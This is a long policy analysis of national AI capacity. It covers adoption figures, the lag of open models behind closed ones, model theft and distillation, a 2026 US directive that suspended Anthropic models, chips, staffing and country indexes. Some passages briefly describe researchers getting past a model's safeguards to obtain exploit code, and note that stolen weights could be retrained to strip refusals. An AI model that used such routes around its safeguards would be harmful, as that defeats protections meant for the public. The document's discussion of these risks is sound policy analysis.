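Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. It uses anonymous data from its own software and adjusts for internet access and the mix of devices in each country. In the first quarter of 2026 the world figure rose from 16.3 to 17.8 percent, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1 percent. The United States, which has most of the strongest developers, was 21st with 31.3 percent. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives Singapore 63.4 percent, Norway 48.6 percent and Ireland 48.4 percent, although none has a frontier developer.

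Rich countries have been pulling ahead in AI adoption. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* reports that adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the Global North, where it had reached 24.7 percent, as in the Global South.

Anthropic's *Economic Index* divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per working-age person. In the September 2025 edition, based on a sample of a million conversations, Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.6 and the United States 3.6. India ranked second in total use but scored only 0.27 because its population is so large.

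| Measure | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, early 2026 | People aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product | 31.3% | Coverage poor in places |
| Household survey, August 2025 | Adults aged 18 to 64 who say they use generative AI | 54.6% | Not covered |
| Figures in China Innovation Watch, December 2025 | Chinese users of generative AI | Cites 54.6% | 42.8% (602 million people) |
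| Anthropic, September 2025 | Use of Claude relative to population | 3.6 times average | Claude isn't sold there |

The American figure differs by 23 percentage points between the first two rows. Microsoft's measure covers only selected websites and apps and leaves out AI built into office software, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). The gap between 54.6 and 42.8 percent would be smaller if both figures covered the same age groups. The 602 million Chinese users are 42.8 percent of the whole population, including small children and the very old, while the American percentage matches that of the household survey, which covers only working-age adults.

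None of these measures distinguishes a person who asked for one recipe from an engineer who runs agents all day. Ding gives little weight to surveys in which 90 percent of firms say they use AI. He prefers to look at which industries advertise for AI engineers and how many tokens those industries pay for. Job advertisements are probably the better sign, because a badly designed agent can use far more tokens than a good one that does the same work.

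### Will AI spread as slowly as electricity?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people, organisations and laws change slowly however fast the models improve, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They note that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If AI saves a quarter of the time people spend using it, productivity rises by less than 0.9 percent even at the higher figure.

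The speed of adoption is the main evidence against the view that AI will spread slowly. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, a larger share of Americans used generative AI than had used the internet at the same stage. A firm needed a new building to get the most out of electric motors, but anyone with a phone can start using a chatbot. If Microsoft's estimate of the share of the world's working-age people who use AI keeps rising by 1.5 percentage points a quarter, it will reach half in about five and a half years. Factory electrification took four decades to reach half. But the two measures are not equivalent, because a motor that drove a lathe all day did much more for output than an occasional question to a chatbot.

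Agents strengthen the case for a faster spread because they can do much of the work of connecting themselves to old software. If this cut the parts manufacturer's time on training and reorganisation from 10 to 3 percent, first-year output would fall to 97 instead of 90. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might drive its own diffusion in this way. Ding calls this kind of argument reasonable but expects that people will still have to monitor the systems and reorganise the work. He also suggests that using agents may come to depend mostly on communicating well, in which case countries will need fewer engineers and more people who can describe a task precisely and judge the result.

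However, an agent that fits into the old procedure is like the big electric motor attached to the old shaft. It is quick to install, but the firm keeps all the steps that made the work slow. The larger gains will probably still come from redesigning the work, and a manager who has already had an easy gain may feel less pressure to do that. New firms can design their work around agents from the beginning, and established ones may then have to follow or lose customers.

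Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right about hospitals, courts and power stations, where a mistake can kill someone or the law fixes the procedure. Their timetable looks too slow for software, accounting and other office work, where firms can check results easily and change methods without anyone's permission. If agents halved the time needed for tasks that take up a fifth of all working hours, they would save 10 percent of working time, more than ten times Narayanan and Kapoor's upper figure for 2024.

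### What a government can do

Training is the most direct way to build skill infrastructure. Suppose a country with ten million workers wants one developer of the kind Ding describes for every 500 workers, or 20,000 developers. A six-month course at $10,000 each would cost $200 million, and paying the trainees half a $60,000 salary would add $600 million. The $800 million total is about 4 percent of the $18 billion estimated earlier for chips and buildings to serve the same number of workers. Ding recommends using community colleges for this training and, given Japan's experience, letting each college set its own courses.

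If all ten million workers spend a tenth of one year on training and reorganisation, their time will cost firms $60 billion, more than three times the cost of the chips. Governments cannot pay for that, but they can make the work easier.

Common standards save firms from solving the same problem separately. If a country's firms use 50 accounting programs and 20 AI tools, connecting every program to every tool takes 1,000 pieces of software. With one agreed data format, it takes 70. A government can speed up adoption of the format by requiring it for tax returns and public contracts. It can also publish test results for common tasks in the national language, since a firm with twelve employees can't evaluate models itself.

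Small firms also need access to computing and advice. Ding suggests subsidised computing for ordinary universities and small businesses, advisers who visit firms, and vouchers that firms can spend on learning new techniques. He cites Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, which do applied research with companies, as an example of organisations that carry knowledge from laboratories to industry.

A British experiment gives reason for caution about vouchers, a popular policy. In the Creative Credits scheme, which began in 2009, the innovation charity Nesta used a lottery to give 150 small firms in the Manchester area £4,000 each to spend on creative services such as web design and video. After six months, the winners had introduced more new products than the losers and their sales had grown faster, but after a year the difference had disappeared. A government that offers AI vouchers should also use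 a lottery and measure the results for several years, because the J-curve suggests that results after six months will be a poor guide to whether the money was well spent.

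## Keeping the capability current and protected from cut-off

Model weights don't degrade, so a state that downloaded Kimi K3 in July 2026 could get equally good answers from it in ten years, given compatible software and working chips. But the model will lack information about events after its training unless someone supplies it, and other countries will be using better models. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro only 100 days after those of K3. The benefits office can put this year's rules in the prompt and keep using an old model for a while. An agency that defends computer networks will need to upgrade sooner, because attackers will use the best model they can get.

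A state can also lose access to a model it relies on. In June 2026, a US government order led to a worldwide shutdown of two of the strongest models in under five hours.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score and the open model's weights coming out. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until the next open release, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Earlier models had similar lags at release: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for K3.

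Other measures show a wider gap. On Epoch AI's own index, the gap has averaged four months since January 2026, which is about the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, so the three-month estimate may understate how far behind open models are.

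The gap is also wider in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model in October. Mantell and Stewart give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. K3.1 Pro has since done better, performing about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, according to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, so an open model took 148 days, or about five months, to match it on these tests.

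A state's own delays add to the gap:

lag in service = gap between open and closed models + time to approve and install

If a ministry takes nine months to approve each open model, its officials will work with a model that is about a year behind the best closed models. Shortening the approval to three months would gain the ministry six months, while obtaining the best closed model and approving it just as slowly would gain about three.

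### What a thief gains

Suppose a thief copies a closed model and needs two months to get it running without the developer's help. If the gap stays the same, the thief's lead over anyone who downloads an open model is:

lead = time until an open model catches up − age of the model when stolen − time to install it

| | General work | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Time until an open model catches up | 3 months | 6.5 months |
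| Lead if stolen on the day of release | 1 month | 4.5 months |
| Lead if stolen four months after release | None | 0.5 months |
| Lead if stolen three months before release | 4 months | 7.5 months |

A licensed copy also becomes outdated. If a ministry spends four months negotiating for a single version, it may pay for a model no better than one it could download. The contract should therefore cover the model's successors.

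An unreleased model would be worth more for reasons besides the longer lead. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Anthropic's report that a preview of its most advanced model found critical weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. A thief who obtained such a model early could exploit those weaknesses before software makers fixed many of them.

The model might also speed up the thief's AI research. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes research five times faster. If it sped up all of the work, six months would produce thirty months of progress. But if half the original research time goes on experiments that have to wait for chips, the overall pace rises to only 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 5), or about 1.7 times the original, and six months produce ten months of progress. The developer has the same model and probably more chips, so the theft may only keep the thief from falling further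 behind.

A thief can use the model without the developer's restrictions. Some of the most important safeguards on Anthropic's public model, Claude Fable 5, are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. They run alongside the model, so a thief who took only the weights would not have them, and could retrain the model to remove any remaining refusals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to approved partners. A thief with Fable 5's weights would therefore have most of Mythos 5's capabilities.

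The weights reveal little about how to make the next model, but Banerjee adds that if the developer trained the model on internal research documents, the thief could get some of their contents by questioning it. Another state might pay over $100 million for the weights, but Banerjee doubts that they are worth much when a free model is only a few months behind. A public service based on them would struggle to match the developer's prices, and the developer could identify its own model by typing in a secret phrase that it had trained the model to recognise. Once free models catch up, the thief has to steal again from a developer that has probably improved its security.

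### Training on another model's outputs

A developer can also catch up by distillation, which requires access to the stronger model's answers but not its weights. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes what three American developers disclosed in February 2026. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these. Moonshot concentrated on tool use and reasoning by agents, while DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so it could use the grades to train its own model. OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts on their models.

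Such campaigns are hard to stop, perhaps partly because each account can look like an ordinary user's. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, no more than a busy programmer might need. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. The data were probably also cheap. If each answer had 2,000 tokens at $20 per million, all 16 million would have cost about $640,000.

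It is much harder to tell how far the answers improved the imitators' models. Just Security argues for sanctions on the three companies but accepts that outsiders can't easily measure the benefit. 佘 (2026) argues in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that K3.1 Pro disproves the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on imitation, because Moonshot improved it after American developers had tightened their defences. Moonshot credits new architecture for K3's performance. This is reasonable evidence against the strongest version of the claim, but Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier.

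To train a model on a stronger model's answers, a state needs chips, access to the stronger model, a good model to start from, and researchers who can turn the answers into useful training data. It also has to wait until the stronger model is on sale, and the seller may cut off its access. A state without an experienced research team would do better to download K3.1 Pro, which already includes whatever Moonshot learned from Claude.

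### The US directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before Anthropic could export or transfer Fable or Mythos to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. This was an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company without first publishing a general rule.

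Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Willison (2026) had set up a program that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered at 9:57 p.m. and was unavailable at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that its other models weren't affected.

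The government's reasons are still partly unclear. Anthropic says officials acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software weaknesses and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could write the same exploit, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the letter cited possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might imitate it.

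On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored that model to a group of American organisations. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, slightly more restricted than before. A new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stopped harmless programming requests more often. Blocked requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

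Government control over new models has continued in other forms. On the same day as the Mythos exemptions, AFP (2026) reported that OpenAI was restricting the limited release of a new model to the US. According to Compliance Week, an executive order issued ten days before the shutdown called for a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the threat of immediate export controls backs the arrangement. Anthropic has promised officials earlier access to its models, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems.

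The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. The legal scholar Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, replies that the order may have reflected a real security concern and shouldn't be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The motive affects how likely another shutdown is, but a shutdown would disrupt a hospital or ministry that relies on the model whatever the motive.

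Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, or 5 percent of a year. A promise of 99.9 percent availability allows less than nine hours of downtime a year, but such promises usually exclude interruptions required by law. Buying Fable 5 through a different cloud company didn't help, because the order applied to Anthropic and all the cloud platforms lost the model at the same time. Customers whose harness could switch to Opus 4.8 could keep working, with some loss of quality. Switching to Opus 4.8 would have failed if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, so a ministry's fallback should come from a different developer and preferably run on the ministry's own machines.

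### Ways to stay current

The costs of training and of running open models below come mostly from Woodward and Rogoyski. The delays are rough estimates.

| Choice | Cost | Delay behind the best public models | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access with guarantees | $11 million to $23 million a year for 100,000 officials' questions | None once approved | The developer or its government |
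| Open weights in national storage | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly for chips | 3 months, or 6 to 7 for hacking | Nobody can withdraw the copy, but developers can stop publishing new ones |
| Licensed copy | A negotiated fee plus the same chips | None at first, then growing until the next version | The developer if it holds the keys, and its government for updates |
| Shared regional model | $3 billion to $5 billion for 100,000 chips, split between members | At least a year or two for the first model | Chip suppliers or other members |
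| Further training of an open model | Under $10 million per model for a language or special field | A few months more than the open model | Nobody for the existing copy, though progress depends on new releases |
| Training from scratch | Hundreds of millions of dollars per frontier model now, $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027 | Several years for a new team | Chip suppliers, or a parliament that stops paying |

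The hosted figure assumes that each official asks 20 questions a day for 220 days a year, with the 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out used earlier. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives that model's price as $2 per million tokens in and $10 per million out, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Each question therefore costs 2.6 cents, and the year's 440 million questions cost $11.4 million. Answering them on the ministry's own chips would cost about $26 million a year, if we spread the $96 million over four years and add electricity. Longer reasoning or agents would raise the hosted bill considerably.

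The ministry can therefore afford independence for this kind of work, but it doesn't have to own enough chips for everything. It could use a hosted model on ordinary days and own a fifth of the full capacity for emergencies. That would cost $13 million for 216 chips and $6 million for the building and its power supply, or about $5 million a year over four years. In a shutdown like the one in June, payments and emergency services would get the reserve, while everyone else waited or worked by hand.

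A guarantee in the developer's contract can't override an order from the developer's government. The ministry also needs an agreement with that government, ideally one that grants a licence in advance and requires notice before any withdrawal. Such agreements require concessions. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for better access to American technology. The exporting country could still break its promise in a crisis.

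Ten countries could share a regional model and split a $4 billion cluster for $400 million each, not counting staff. They would have to agree where to put the cluster and whose work comes first in an emergency. A member served from a neighbour's data centre has replaced one foreign dependence with another, unless it receives the weights and has the chips to run them.

Further training is the cheapest way to improve a downloaded model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from later training. Z.ai released the two models about two months apart. A ministry shouldn't expect the same gains, because Z.ai is an experienced developer, but the example shows that one base model can support several rounds of improvement. The ministry should keep its training data and tests so it can repeat the work when a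 better base model comes out.

Training from scratch commits a state to repeated and rapidly growing costs. If a competitive model costs $500 million this year and costs grow by a factor of 2.4 annually, three yearly models will cost:

$500 million + $1.2 billion + $2.88 billion = $4.58 billion

Training a model to a given level of ability becomes much cheaper over time. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions to reproduce in 2026, but a state can already download a better model. A small training project makes sense mainly if the state wants to teach its researchers or can't trust any foreign model, and it should judge the project by those aims.

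### If open releases stop

Storing open weights protects a state from losing the model it has but not from falling behind. If a state stores K3.1 Pro today and no stronger open model appears for a year, its model will be about 15 months behind the best closed models.

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to keep publishing weights. An open release lets them draw on other companies' chips, as Moonshot did with K3, and they can still sell access and subscriptions. But that motive will weaken if Chinese developers get enough chips to serve all their customers, or if they lose too many customers to companies that host the weights. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. It also expects that closed developers could pull ahead by training continually on feedback from their users, which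 would be hard to copy for a developer that publishes weights and never sees how others use them.

Governments could also restrict access to models. Compliance Week points out that China has had release rules since 2023 and could extend them to finished models with a few additions. In July 2026 there were reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models. A trade association representing 179 founders and companies wrote to the US government on 22 July supporting continued access, and two days later firms including Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta published a joint defence of open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

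If Chinese releases ended, American open models would be the main replacement. On 3 December the strongest of these, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models by Raschka's measure, so losing the Chinese models would roughly double the gap from three months to six. That loss would matter, but the state would still have a model capable of most government work.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep lawfully obtained weights and the means to run them, and not to count on a download site staying available. Ten files the size of K3 would take under 16 terabytes. The state should store the matching serving software, chip drivers and chat template with the weights, because a missing component may be impossible to find after a cut-off.

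An analyst can track how long a developer takes to release a model's weights after launch. The delay was eleven days for K3 and twelve for K3.1 Pro. A developer that starts waiting six months, or publishes only the weights of its smaller models, may be moving away from open releases without announcing it.

### Replacing chips and keeping specialists

A state that loses its chip supplier has much more time to react than one that loses access to a hosted model. If 5 percent of the 2,040 chips in the larger government service fail each year and the state can't replace them, it will still have about 1,750 after three years. The bigger problem is that newer models may need more memory, or number formats that the old chips handle slowly, as with K3 on the H100.

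If the state replaces a quarter of its chips every year, it will buy 510 each year for about $31 million. This avoids one large purchase every four years and ensures that the state always has some recent chips. But its engineers will have to run a mix of old and new chips, and every purchase gives the exporting country another chance to block the sale.

Specialists leave faster than chips fail. If a fifth of a team's engineers leave each year, only about half of the original members will remain after three years. New engineers need to work alongside experienced ones through at least one change of model, since many of the faults described earlier appear only when someone installs unfamiliar software. Changing models twice a year keeps the team in practice and soon gives each newcomer that experience. A team that has run the same model for three years may have nobody left who knows how to replace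 it.

The model version a ministry runs can help an outside analyst judge whether it is able to upgrade. A ministry that still runs K3 a month after K3.1 Pro came out may just be testing the new model carefully. If it still runs K3 two years later, the reason is more likely to be a lack of engineers, a contract that names one model, or chips with too little memory for the newer model.

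## Judging whether a country's capacity is complete

A country's AI capacity is complete when it has everything it needs for the work it wants done. Some countries only want to use foreign models reliably. They don't need their own chips, but they do need a second supplier, people who can test the models, connections to real records, trained users and officials with the authority to act on the output. National control is a more demanding goal, because the country must also run models on its own machines and adapt them to its languages and work. The most ambitious goal is to produce frontier models.

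Woodward and Rogoyski judge that no state besides the United States and China is on a credible path to doing that independently. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Even all five together would have fewer chips than the 550,000 at Colossus 2, a single site run by the American company SpaceXAI.

A country can partly reach one of these levels before completing an earlier one. For example, a national laboratory may have adapted an excellent model while staff at the benefits office still copy figures between screens by hand. That country has some national control but hardly any reliable use.

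### A checklist

The minimum levels below are rough. They come from the estimates in earlier sections and assume a government with 100,000 officials.

| Capacity | Sign that it exists | Minimum | Usual false sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Work continues when one supplier fails | Two developers under different governments, and a tested way to switch | A signing ceremony with one developer |
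| Chips and power | Steady electricity use for months | About 200 chips for essential services, or 1,000 for everyone's questions | Announced chips that nobody has powered |
| Engineers | The state's own staff install a new model | Five to ten, for a popular open-weight model | A demonstration by the supplier's staff |
| Testing | Testers sometimes delay or reject a model | About 15 people, with tests in each national language | The developer's own scores |
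| Security | The agency completes its auditors' recommendations | Verified copies, limited access, and logs that someone reads | A policy that accepts every recommendation |
| Data and connections | Software fetches live records | One busy public service connected from end to end | A data portal that few agencies use |
| Trained users | Waiting times fall, and staff complain during outages | Most staff in that service use the system every week | A large purchase of licences |
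| Legal authority | After losing an appeal, the agency corrects similar cases | A named official for each use, with the power to stop it | A published strategy |
| Adaptation | Officials prefer the national version in blind comparisons | It beats the unmodified model on local tasks | A national model that nobody uses |
| Spread through the economy | Ordinary firms advertise for AI engineers | One developer for every 500 workers | A survey in which 90 percent of firms "use AI" |
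| Renewal | Officials use a model less than a year old | A yearly budget for upgrades, chips and staff | A launch with no second version |

A country that only wants to use foreign models can skip the rows on chips and adaptation. It can't skip the others.

A count of a country's working chips can easily overstate the computing capacity its government can use. Prabhakar and colleagues distinguish public supercomputers, private companies' clusters and commercial cloud regions, which give a government very different kinds of access. Japan's ABCI 3.0, a shared public machine, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, enough to hold 383 copies of Kimi K3, but the access rules determine whether a ministry could use any of those chips in an emergency. A new cloud region may contain very few AI chips, and the provider may have promised those to other customers.

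It is also hard to tell from a national model's launch whether anyone uses it. Apertus, which Swiss researchers trained from scratch, performs well below the frontier. But the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and the adapted version outperformed Meta's Llama Scout, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Even though only one office uses it for one task, that use is better evidence of capacity than a minister's speech.

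An analyst who looks only at approved programmes will also underestimate how many officials use AI. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, which reports a survey of 60 economies, finds that officials often adopt AI informally for individual tasks, before any guidance is issued. Counting all these officials as evidence of capacity would overstate it, because nobody has tested the tools they use or connected them to official records.

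### What the country rankings measure

India ranks third, 27th or 72nd in the world in AI, depending on the ranking. Each figure is defensible because the rankings measure different things.

India's third place comes from Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool. According to Stanford HAI's *United States, China, and United Kingdom Lead the Global AI Ranking*, the tool compares 36 countries on 42 indicators covering research, the economy, education, policy and other subjects. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives the 2024 scores as 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China, 21.59 for India, 17.24 for South Korea and 16.64 for the United Kingdom. Users can choose between national totals and figures per person, and India's population of 1.4 billion gives it an advantage in totals. The tool describes how active a country's AI sector is, but an active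 sector may do little for government bodies such as the tax office. The tool also leaves out most small states.

The 72nd place is from the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which covers 174 countries. According to the IMF's note on its method, a country's score is the simple average of four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital, technological innovation and legal frameworks. IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India* reports scores of 0.80 for Singapore, 0.78 for Denmark, 0.77 for the United States, 0.63 for China and 0.49 for India. The index measures general conditions for adopting AI, and its data are from 2023, so it doesn't show whether a country has bought chips since then.

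The Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) scores 195 governments on 69 indicators, grouped into six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. The United States ranks first, France second, the United Kingdom third, China eighth and India 27th. Iida and colleagues think China's true position is higher, because outsiders can see so little of what its government does.

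Of the three indexes, this one comes closest to measuring what a government can do, but some of its scores are hard to believe. Switzerland and Libya both get 39.00 for policy capacity. Uganda gets 70.84 for public sector adoption, ahead of the United Kingdom with 68.93 and China with 49.02. The adoption pillar relies on digital policy and online services, so a government may score well for a good website even if its offices haven't changed how they work.

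Oxford Insights also published wrong scores in December 2025 and replaced them in January. The correction moved China from sixth to eighth, South Korea from eighth to fifth and the Philippines from 49th to 43rd (original ranks from Cruz, 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*). Stanford's results have also changed. Its 2024 edition placed the United Kingdom third and the United Arab Emirates fifth, according to Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings*, but the next edition ranked Britain sixth for 2023. The news organisation Tortoise ranked the Emirates 20th in 2024, according to figures reproduced by Chatham House. A difference of a few places between two countries, or between two years, therefore means very little.

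The Sovereign AI Index, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts government-backed projects to build domestic computing, models or datasets rather than scoring countries. It leaves out the United States and China, according to CNAS's note on its method, *Sovereign AI Index* (2026). The first edition, in April, had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* in Consensus Drift, a newsletter by one of the index's creators. The August update had 184 projects in 67 countries. India has the most, with 11, and 40 percent of the countries have only one.

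CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that 59 percent of the projects it covers build infrastructure, 32 percent build models and only 9 percent concern data. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed funding. More than three-fifths of the projects name a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have at least one American partner.

CNAS warns that the totals in its index mix money already spent with money that governments have only announced. The index also can't show whether anyone uses what the projects produce, and it has little information on engineers, testers or legal authority. Its figures on foreign partners can miss reliance on foreign suppliers. The entry for A.X K1, a South Korean model, lists only South Korean partners, but SK Telecom trained the model on as many as 1,536 Nvidia chips. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign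 partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August, and projects like this one may account for part of that increase.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose we score two countries from 0 to 1 on chips, engineers, data and trained users. Country A has 0.9 for chips, engineers and data but only 0.1 for trained users. Country B has 0.6 for everything. The ordinary average puts A first:

A: (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.70

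B: (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6) ÷ 4 = 0.60

The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the fourth root, puts B first:

A: (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^¼ ≈ 0.52

B: (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6)^¼ = 0.60

B also ranks higher if we compare only each country's weakest score, which is 0.6 for B and 0.1 for A. If almost nobody in country A can use the model, most of its chips will sit idle, so good chips can't make up for untrained users the way they do in an ordinary average.

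The economist Michael Kremer worked out the consequences of this kind of dependence in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, although thousands of other parts worked. In a simplified form of Kremer's model, each task preserves a fraction q of the product's value:

output = S × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

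S is what the organisation would produce if it did every task perfectly. Small shortfalls compound quickly in this model. An organisation that does seven tasks at 95 percent quality produces 70 percent of S, while one that does them at 80 percent produces 21 percent.

A government can also use this model to decide what to improve. Country A would double its output by raising its score for trained users from 0.1 to 0.2, but would gain only 11 percent by raising its score for chips from 0.9 to a perfect 1. In the benefits office described earlier, where output equalled the smallest of three numbers, more chips did not increase output. Real governments are probably somewhere between these models and the ordinary average, because good agents can partly make up for missing programmers and messy data.

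The choice of average can also change the order of real countries. Across the six Oxford Insights pillars, the United Arab Emirates has an ordinary average of 69.51 and India has 69.45. On the geometric mean, India leads with 68.2 to 67.4 for the Emirates, whose weakest score is 43.15, for resilience. Neither average is the official one. UCLA's *Data Critique* notes that the 2024 edition weighted everything equally, but the 2025 edition can't have, because Estonia averages 75.1 and still ranks below the Emirates.

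Replacing every ordinary average with a geometric mean wouldn't solve the problem, though. Bolivia scores zero for policy capacity, so its geometric mean would be zero, even though it scores 45 for public sector adoption. A geometric mean is also very sensitive to a flawed indicator, such as the one that gives Switzerland the same score as Libya. Before we treat a low score as a bottleneck, we have to check whether the work depends on what it measures. The resilience pillar covers the social, economic and environmental effects of AI as well as security. A country could handle some of those badly for years and still run an efficient benefits office.

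### Buying in what is missing

Suppose country A had plenty of trained users and its low score was for chips. It could rent chips from a cloud company and raise that score from 0.1 to 0.8 within months. By Kremer's formula, its output would then be four and a half times B's. The ordinary average would have been a good guide to A's potential, because A could rent the capacity it lacked.

A state can easily buy model access, cloud computing and standard software, but a supplier or its government can withdraw them. It can also hire foreign engineers, which may be easier than before. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Stanford finding that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. The state still needs a few experts of its own to judge the engineers' work. It can rely on others for some testing, but if Paraguay, for example, wants a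 model tested on its benefit claims in Guaraní, it will have to do that itself.

A state can't buy every capacity it needs. A supplier can sell training courses but can't give officials the time to attend them. No foreign company can supply a correct register of the country's citizens, and only parliament can change the rule on signatures. The capacities a state can't buy also take the longest to build, so an analyst who has time to examine only a few should start with them.

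### The UAE, India and the United Kingdom

The United Arab Emirates has few people and a lot of money, India has many people and little money, and the United Kingdom has strong institutions but old computer systems. Joshi (2026) compares the Emirates and India in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Woodward and Rogoyski examine all three countries.

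| | United Arab Emirates | India | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $148 billion at home and abroad since the start of 2024 | Nearly $1.3 billion of public money for infrastructure over five years | £2 billion for public computing by 2030, and £500 million for domestic firms |
| Computing | Over 4,000 recent Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi's government cloud, and a 5-gigawatt campus planned | 38,000 chips in the national programme | 21 exaflops of public AI computing |
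| Staff | Many specialists come from abroad | A very large pool of engineers | Over 100 technical staff at the AI Security Institute, but about half of government digital posts advertised in 2024 went unfilled |
| Use | 70.1 percent of working-age people, the highest share in the world | 0.27 times the world average use of Claude per working-age person | 20,000 officials in the largest Copilot trial |
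| Foreign dependence | American chips, cloud software and export conditions | American chips and cloud services, and some Emirati money | American chips and frontier models |

The figures for use come from different measures, so we can't compare them across the row. Similarly, Prabhakar and colleagues refuse to combine estimates of the AI workforce into one ranking because sources define the jobs differently. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, but a chip's rating depends on how precise the calculations are.

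A budget is a poor guide to how much computing a country has. CNAS lists a budget of $3.54 billion for Abu Dhabi's government cloud, or about $885,000 for each of its 4,000 chips. The cost assumptions used earlier come to about $89,000 per chip, including the building and its power supply. The budget must therefore cover far more than chips, and an analyst who used it to estimate the number of chips would get a figure about ten times too high.

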